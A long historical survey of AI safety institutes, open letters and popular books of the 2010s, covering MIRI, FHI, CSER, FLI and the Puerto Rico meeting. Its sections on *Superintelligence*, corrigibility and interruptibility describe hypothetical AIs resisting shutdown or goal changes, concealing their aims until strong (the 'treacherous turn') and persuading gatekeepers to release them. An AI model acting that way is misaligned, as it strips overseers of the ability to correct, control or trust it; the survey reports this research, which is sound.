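# AI safety institutes, open letters and popular books of the 2010s: who founded them, why, and what came of them

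## The institutes, letters and books of the 2010s in outline

Between 2010 and 2020 a few dozen researchers, philosophers and technology entrepreneurs founded most of the institutes that study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They also organised the open letters and wrote the popular books that made the future of AI a subject of public debate. They disagreed about the danger. Some feared that advanced AI could kill everyone, while others worried about software that already influenced who got a loan or a job interview. A number of prominent researchers dismissed the fears as science fiction.

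### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The AI programs of the early 2010s each did a narrow task, such as recognising faces or translating text. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The usual argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence is the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same again, and machines would soon far exceed human ability.

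Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Under this definition, a worldwide tyranny that never ended would count even if everyone survived it. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* defines the term more narrowly, as a risk that threatens the existence of our species.

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and in the 2010s people who used the phrase often had very advanced future systems in mind. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use. People disagree about where the border between them lies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, which would include work on biased algorithms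 and breaches of privacy. They find that in practice safety researchers often reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias as marginal. They argue that the label matters because it affects who works with whom and which experts take part in political debate.

Writers of the 2010s usually called harm from existing systems a near-term concern and harm from much more capable future systems a long-term concern. These labels conflate when a harm will arrive with how bad it will be. Someone who expects AGI within ten years would consider even extinction a fairly near-term concern.

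Effective altruism is a movement, organised from about 2011, that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a Californian institute concerned with AI risk, listed its four focus areas as poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and the growth of the movement. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, AI safety came under the long-term future. The view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority later became known as longtermism.

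### What existed in 2010

Two small institutes already worked on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky concluded only in the next few years that such a system might not share human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had only three salaried research staff besides its director in the early years, and that they spent much of their time on the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

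In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on long-term AI futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. The panel's remit included the prospect that computers would match or surpass human abilities. One subgroup studied long-term fears, another shorter-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI, and a third law and ethics. The panel met in person in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the control of genetic engineering in 1975.

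Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The panellists wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do, but the long-term subgroup suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden technical advance, but AI researchers, the two chairs wrote, openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

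### Why the wave came when it did

Within about five years that mood had changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from the middle of the decade, Selman described a new sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers and gave machine perception as the main cause. After more than fifty years, systems were starting to see and hear. Researchers had long built planning and reasoning techniques on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptions. Selman's example of the result was Stanley, a driverless car of 2005 that in effect drove blind. Those older techniques could now use what machines perceived.

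Perception improved because of deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple connected units learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its core ideas date from the mid-1980s, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than anyone then had, and many researchers had moved on to other methods. The advance therefore took the field by surprise, as Selman admitted. The best-known result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin.

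Eight of the 25 people on the participant list in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, including Horvitz and Selman, are also among the prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their signatures are only weak evidence that they had changed their minds about the dangers of AI. The letter calls for research on making AI do what people want and never mentions extinction, and Oren Etzioni, one of the eight, wrote an article in 2016 denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

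Money is the other half of the explanation. The signatories of the 2015 letter pointed out that once a technique leaves the laboratory, even a small improvement can be worth large sums, which attract more investment in research. Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 is an example. DeepMind was a young London company with hardly any products, whose founders wanted to build general-purpose learning programs. Google would not comment on the price, Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014) reported for Reuters, but the trade news site MrWeb put the reported figure at $400 million to $500 million. Hustad reported in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* that Google also agreed to set up an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

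Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That October the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol before a very large audience.

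The first institutes and ideas of the decade predate the deep learning results of 2012. Bostrom's book began in 2009 as a chapter on AI that grew too long for a book about existential risk. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and the conversation that led to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took place in 2011. The 2012 results brought the people behind these projects an audience and money. AlphaGo came after most of the institutes concerned with extinction had been founded. Deep learning also does little to explain the institutes concerned with present harm, whose founders were reacting to software that employers, lenders and courts had already bought. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which helped bring that concern to general readers, deals largely with ordinary statistical scoring.

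### Five positions and three disputes

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the founders of CSER feared that advanced AI might end human civilisation or permanently cripple it, and wanted research on how to prevent that. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, worked with other senior computer scientists to make safety an ordinary part of AI research. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI thought people who cared about safety should build advanced AI themselves, ahead of others. Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini studied the harm that AI systems were already doing, for instance when face-analysis software failed to recognise some people. Etzioni, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and others thought the alarm about superintelligence was mistaken, or at least far too early.

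Some people who warned about AI also supported its development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and co-founded two institutes that warned about the technology it hoped to build.

Critics of the extinction warnings argued that they took attention and money away from people AI was already harming. A few wealthy donors funded many of the institutes, which raised the question of whether the donors had also chosen what the institutes studied. Participants and observers still disagree about how much the institutes, letters and books changed research, company practice and law.

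### The chronology

Most of the dates for institutes and letters come from Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* and the *Timeline*. The place given for a book is where its author worked.

| Year | Name | Founders or authors | Place | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | London | Programs that learn to solve complex problems untaught |
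| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Cambridge, England | Study and reduction of existential risks |
| 2013 | *Our Final Invention* (book) | James Barrat | United States | Warning about AI at or above human level |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and others | Boston area | Reduction of existential risks |
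| 2014 | *Superintelligence* (book) | Nick Bostrom | Oxford | Dangers of superintelligence and strategies for meeting them |
| 2014 | One Hundred Year Study on AI | Eric Horvitz | Stanford | Long-running study of AI's effects on society |
| 2014 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML, workshop) | Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt | Montreal | Research on fair and accountable algorithms |
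| 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | FLI | Puerto Rico | Research on making AI do what people want |
| 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | FLI | Buenos Aires | Ban on offensive weapons beyond human control |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | San Francisco | Advanced AI for the benefit of humanity |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Stuart Russell | Berkeley | AI systems that benefit humans |
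| 2016 | *Weapons of Math Destruction* (book) | Cathy O'Neil | New York | Harm from opaque scoring models |
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | San Francisco | Best practice across the industry |
| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | Huw Price, Stephen Cave | Cambridge, England | Study of AI's opportunities and challenges |
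| 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League | Joy Buolamwini | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Exposure of bias in algorithms |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | FLI | Asilomar, California | 23 guidelines for AI research and policy |
| 2017 | *Life 3.0* (book) | Max Tegmark | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Choice among possible futures with advanced AI |
| 2017 | AI Now Institute | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | New York | Study of AI's social consequences |
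| 2018 | Letter against Project Maven | Google employees | California | End to Google's work on a Pentagon AI project |
| 2019 | *Rebooting AI* (book) | Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis | New York | Limits of deep learning and a route to trustworthy AI |
| 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (book) | Melanie Mitchell | Portland, Oregon | What AI can and cannot do |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* (book) | Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Redesign of AI around human preferences |

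### Limits of the record

Participants wrote much of this history. Sandberg says his account of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) will be neither unbiased nor complete. FHI itself, on the page announcing its closure in April 2024, claims a part in the early development of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI governance as ideas. Belfield worked at CSER and was an associate fellow of CFI when he published his survey, though he discusses the safety institutes and the ethics institutes together. The *Timeline* is more lopsided, with a row for most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, some as small as $32,000, but none for the founding of the FAT/ML workshop, the Algorithmic Justice League or AI Now. A reader who relied on it alone would learn very little about the research on present harm.

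Founding dates differ between sources. The Partnership on AI's *DeepMind*, the company's member entry, dates its founding to 2010, MrWeb to 2011, and Oreskovic and Roumeliotis to 2012. CSER's date depends on what counts as a founding. CSER (2021) counts its ten years from 2011, when Price and Tallinn discussed global catastrophic risk in a Copenhagen taxi. FHI staff explained in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that the founders announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. The *Timeline* dates the launch to July 2013. Similarly, CFI was announced in December 2015 and opened in October 2016. These gaps of a year or two matter mainly when someone argues that one event caused another.

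Signature counts need more care because the letters stayed open for signing. For the letter of January 2015, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers on 11 January, and listed Hawking and Musk among the other signatories. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000 signatures. When *AI Magazine* printed the text that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor's note gave nearly 7,000. The Future of Life Institute's own page now gives "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 at the top, and dates the letter to October 2015, nine months too late. The later totals include everyone who signed, among them investors and at least one journalist, while the first figure covers only AI scientists and safety researchers.

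## The existential-risk institutes in Oxford, Berkeley and Cambridge

The founders of MIRI, FHI and CSER took seriously the possibility that somebody would build a superintelligence whose aims did not match human aims and that nobody could correct once it was running. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but if a machine could outwit the people trying to repair it, they might not get the chance to learn from the first serious one. Research on preventing such an accident therefore had to start long before anyone knew how to build the machine. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gave the fullest version of this argument.

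### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began with five paths by which such an intellect might arise: writing an AI program, scanning a human brain and running a copy of it as software (whole brain emulation), improving brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and making networks of people collectively smarter. He thought the AI path was the most likely to lead to radical superintelligence. He also thought that having several paths made superintelligence more likely, because a dead end on one would not block the others.

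He then asked how quickly a machine of roughly human ability would become radically superintelligent, a transition he called the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence. O, or "optimisation power", is the amount and quality of the design work that goes into improving it, and R, or "recalcitrance", is the difficulty of the next improvement. O grows slowly while people do the design work, but rises with I once the system does most of it. If R stays constant from then on, intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement makes the next one easier, growth is faster than exponential, and if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on R, which nobody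 knew how to measure.

A project that reached superintelligence well before its rivals might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. The outcome would then depend on the machine's goals. Bostrom had already defended two theses about those goals in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, and they became the core of the book.

The "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine that was brilliant in this sense could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human-like values.

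The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so nearly any intelligent agent has reason to pursue them. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people changing its goal, since it would then calculate fewer digits. The book adds greater intelligence, better technology and more resources to the list. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued along similar lines in 2008, but he called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge, and people file their tax returns without feeling one. Bostrom also allowed exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will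 trade with it.

Together, these claims imply that a machine could be dangerous without malice, because people use resources it could put towards its goal and might try to turn it off. Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Testing the machine beforehand would not show whether it was safe, because a weak machine with the wrong goals would do best by cooperating until it was strong. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor discovers that the most thorough way is to turn him into a grinning idiot. If people could still stop it, he wrote, the AI "might temporarily conceal its canny new idea" until they no longer could.

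This left the "control problem" of what designers could do in advance. They could restrict what the machine could do by isolating it from the outside world or installing tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom expected such restrictions to work only for a while. The alternative was to give it goals that people would still endorse when a superintelligence pursued them, or to have it work out what people would want if they had thought longer and knew more. He did not claim to know how to do either.

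Bostrom's conclusion was weaker than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology paper that formally reconstructs his argument, describes an intelligence explosion as only "a serious possibility" and existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of one.

### Objections and replies

Critics had disputed the idea of a fast takeoff before the book came out. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI, debated it with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought that ability grows through many small innovations spread across the whole economy, most of which any single team has to borrow from others, so one team might pull somewhat ahead but would not outgrow everyone else combined. Yudkowsky replied that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, and gave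 human evolution as his example. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Both men argued from analogy, and neither analogy is much evidence of how hard it is to improve software.

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who worked with FHI, later surveyed several groups of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by sometime in the 2040s. The median estimate was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. These answers fit a takeoff of years or decades much better than one of days. But they are weak evidence, since under a third of the people approached replied and some of the groups were audiences at conferences on AGI or the philosophy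 of AI. A takeoff lasting decades would give people more chances to correct mistakes, which weakens the claim that the first failure is final.

Some philosophers objected to the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. They hold that anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it, which suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Bostrom replied that a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths, or could have another desire strong enough to override the moral one. He borrowed an example from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan well.

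This is a good reply, but it only defends a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. The argument still needs a reason to expect that real engineers, who want useful products, would end up giving a machine a harmful goal. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized this gap in a 2015 review of the book. He argued that a superintelligence would know a great deal about people, so its makers could name some admirable people from history and instruct it to do nothing that those people would seriously have disapproved of.

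Bostrom had anticipated an objection like Davis's. He argued that a machine may understand what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. The programmers have to install the goal while the system is too crude to understand an instruction like the one Davis proposed, and once it can understand, it has a reason to protect the goal it already has. Whether this reply works depends on the order in which a system acquires understanding and goals, and in 2015 nobody had a system on which to test that.

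Other critics doubted that advanced AI would have goals of its own. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He suggested that AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky answered that people can easily judge a driving route but would have to trust a far more capable planner, because its plans would be too complex to check.

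Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a similar criticism inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence without any single system that pursued goals in the world. Sandberg thinks this anticipated many later developments in language models. Companies now sell them as services that answer questions, but also as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so Drexler seems to have been right that such services were possible but too hopeful that customers would buy them instead of agents.

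### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

Yudkowsky was 20 and had no university degree when he co-founded the Singularity Institute with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax forms until 2006 listed its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky later said he had at first expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to find the right goals for itself, a view that contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

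Yudkowsky's early work was mostly writing and persuasion. In 2002 and 2005 he ran "AI box" experiments, text conversations in which he played a captive AI and another person played a gatekeeper told not to release it. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in each of the three rounds that the *Timeline* lists up to 2005. He kept the transcripts secret and lost two further rounds, so the experiments show only that some gatekeepers give in to some persuaders. His posts on *Overcoming Bias* had a more lasting effect. *LessWrong*, an online forum from which the institute later drew readers, donors and staff, grew out of them.

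The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the next year. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold the conference and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, a Californian education company, and it took its present name the next month. The *Timeline* treats this as part of a wider separation of AI safety from transhumanism, the movement to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both started out in that movement.

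MIRI's new name came with a switch to mathematics. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, asked whether one could design a goal-directed agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose the agent scores points for its task and has a shutdown button. It has a reason to stop anyone pressing the button if being off scores fewer points than working, and a reason to press the button itself if being off scores more. Armstrong had proposed adjusting the scores so that the agent expects the same total either way and so is indifferent. The four found that such an agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to build it into any new system it creates. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem wide open. MIRI took this as a sign of how early the field was, though critics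 could take it as a sign that the agent was the wrong thing to study.

In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its results by default because it worried that some might speed up the development of dangerous AI. At the end of 2020 its leaders reported that the research they had pursued since 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders could hardly judge that work because MIRI never published most of it.

The institute also reached the public through other people's books. James Barrat, an American documentary film-maker, interviewed Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others for *Our Final Invention* (2013). The book opens with an AI that escapes from its makers, and it told general readers about self-improving machines and their drives a year before Bostrom's book. Barrat also worried that military and intelligence agencies were paying for much of the research and would not wait for it to be safe, a concern Bostrom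 treated more abstractly. His book was a journalist's account and added little to the argument.

In January 2024 MIRI, which had been founded to build a superintelligence, announced that it had turned to policy and public communication because its leaders no longer expected safety research to succeed in time. They wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who was by then MIRI's president, made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that companies train modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone.

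### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's reason for founding FHI is clearest in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated that if humanity survives and spreads through space, there could be so many future lives that losing them would outweigh almost anything else. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. Few universities would fund work based on that premise. James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned philanthropist, believed that the twenty-first century would make or break civilisation, and in 2005 he gave Oxford over £70 million. According to an institute legend recounted by the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors. A small part of the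 gift paid for a few FHI researchers for three years.

Bostrom looked for people who would work on questions without an established method, and he freed them from teaching. Even so, Sandberg admits that some of the 40 journal papers they produced between November 2005 and July 2007 were written to satisfy grants. In 2008, a conference on global catastrophic risks brought together people who had studied asteroids, nuclear war and AI separately. Yudkowsky spoke there and wrote the chapter on AI in the accompanying book.

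FHI's move to AI followed from Bostrom's overlong 2009 chapter. A study group there discussed the drafts and wrote papers on points that came up. In January 2011 FHI held its first AI conference, the Winter Intelligence Conference. Attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI hired Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical safety. By the time the book came out, other researchers had been debating its drafts for more than three years. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Sam Altman, soon to co-found OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

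Many AI researchers still doubted that AI safety was scientific, so FHI staff began publishing at AI conferences. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied learning programs that people repeatedly interrupt. Such a program might learn to avoid interruptions if they lower its score. They proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, does not acquire this bias, and that a simple change removes it from another. The result concerns much simpler systems than the ones Bostrom feared, but other researchers could check it and build on it.

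Solving the technical problem would not be enough if developers were in too much of a hurry to use the solution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, also of FHI, modelled a race in which each team can skimp on safety to finish sooner. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them usually made disaster more likely. So did letting the teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knew it was slightly behind had a reason to cut corners. The model assumes that the winner gains overwhelming power, so it depends on the disputed idea of a takeoff.

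Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies might handle such races. He published its research agenda the next year. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on Chinese AI that corrected several exaggerated beliefs about the rivalry with the United States, and other members proposed a "windfall clause", by which companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits from AI. Katja Grace, working with Dafoe and others, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they answered about 120 years. Either figure can support the argument that research must start decades early, though the gap between them suggests that respondents had no settled forecast.

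The governance programme grew into FHI's largest team. Around 2019 the institute had about 40 staff, and its rooms were so full that people stood through meetings. FHI also ran the Research Scholars Programme, a two-year fellowship for young researchers.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and one of the founders of effective altruism, published *The Precipice*, a general reader's guide to all existential risks, in March 2020. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI with goals at odds with human ones at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in 2021.

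The evidence behind these figures varies greatly in quality. Humans have survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, from which Ord and two colleagues calculated that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000. No such record exists for AI, and the one in ten is Ord's considered judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares start from much the same claims about goals but treat catastrophe as nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, which differs from Ord's figure by almost a factor of ten.

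### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The philosopher Huw Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge when he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn. Price later recalled Tallinn saying that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone who knew software so well took the idea seriously. He brought in Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century without a serious setback. Rees was at least as worried about biotechnology as about AI, and the Cambridge centre has always studied a wider range of dangers than MIRI.

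Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director and for a time worked in both Oxford and Cambridge. Sandberg describes the two institutes as siblings that shared a core interest and went their own ways.

CSER's founders included a former president of the Royal Society, which gave it credentials from the start that FHI had needed years to earn. Much of its AI work was on policy and on misuse by people. Shahar Avin of CSER was a main author of a 2018 report, written with FHI staff and others, on malicious uses of AI such as automated fraud and drone attacks. He also led the design of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and companies competing over advanced AI. Haydn Belfield of CSER and Ord co-wrote, with others, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks.

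In 2023, while FHI was losing its place at Oxford, Cambridge grouped CSER with CFI and a third centre in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

### The closure of FHI

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. The governance team left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

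Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, which he describes as gradual suffocation. He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who ran a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, told Ough that philanthropic money was available to expand the project, but that the university would have found it too difficult to accept. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freeze was meant to throttle the institute.

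Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, saw it differently. FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", he wrote on an effective altruism forum. The offences were small. Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty paid the monthly charges for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's ideas but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. To the dismay of FHI's staff, the letter reached the faculty. Bostrom thought it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

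Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the deeper problem was that the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI had also outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. In it he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology, which some of his colleagues found inadequate. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work. According to Bostrom, the university later said that it had closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage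 it, and that the email had played no part. The public statement says only that Oxford made the decision after reviewing how best to organise its research.

The email cannot have been the original cause, because the freeze came more than two years earlier, but it may well have made a rescue harder. Bureaucracy alone does not explain the closure either, because the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic centre in the same faculty, was still operating when Ough wrote in November 2024. The most likely explanation is that strict rules and the Future of Humanity Institute's carelessness made each other worse. The faculty's account is missing, however, because its chair would not comment and the university sent Ough only its standard statement.

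FHI's senior staff had discussed solving the institute's problems by handing management to a chief executive, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving Oxford altogether, but they valued the university's name and did none of these. Armstrong now runs research at a company he co-founded to develop safe AI. Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was also established with James Martin's gift.

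## The January 2015 open letter and safety as a part of AI research

Stuart Russell wanted AI researchers to treat safety as part of their ordinary work, and he often compared them to civil engineers, who have no separate speciality of building bridges that stay up. A machine that does something its owner never wanted is badly built, so preventing that is the job of the people who build it. Russell took the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky seriously, but an AI researcher can accept his position without any view on when AGI will come, because even a robot vacuum cleaner can have a badly chosen goal.

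### The run-up

On 1 May 2014 the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published an article by Hawking, Russell, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a film in which a dying scientist becomes a superintelligent computer, had just reached cinemas, and the four warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They spent much of the article complaining that only a few small institutes were preparing for advanced AI. They compared this to answering a message from aliens due to arrive in a few decades by promising to leave the lights on. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four, so the article did little to show that other AI researchers shared the concern.

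Musk joined in that August, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Tegmark had meanwhile founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the spring of 2014 with Jaan Tallinn; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University. They launched it in May with a panel discussion at MIT, and Hawking and Musk joined its scientific advisory board. The founders were also concerned about nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but their first large project was on AI. They ran it without paid staff, which Open Philanthropy thought "somewhat risky" when it considered funding them in 2015.

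### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The *LessWrong* post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* notes that the organisers did not announce the meeting until it was over.

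Only two of the scientific committee's eleven members, Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, came from outside AI. The others included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. About 80 people came, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, most of the staff of the existential-risk institutes, Google's general counsel, several economists, a few lawyers and Robin Hanson, who had argued against a fast takeoff. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the researchers most closely associated with deep learning, signed the letter but do not appear in the group photograph.

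The programme separated the timing of human-level AI from its consequences, two questions that public debate usually combined. On the Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed whether and when anyone would build it, and the organisers asked them to leave the consequences for later. In the afternoon Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Tegmark later wrote that the median guess among the AI researchers for human-level AI was 2045, and that some thought it would take centuries. The other sessions covered jobs, the economy and law, with long breaks for discussion on the beach.

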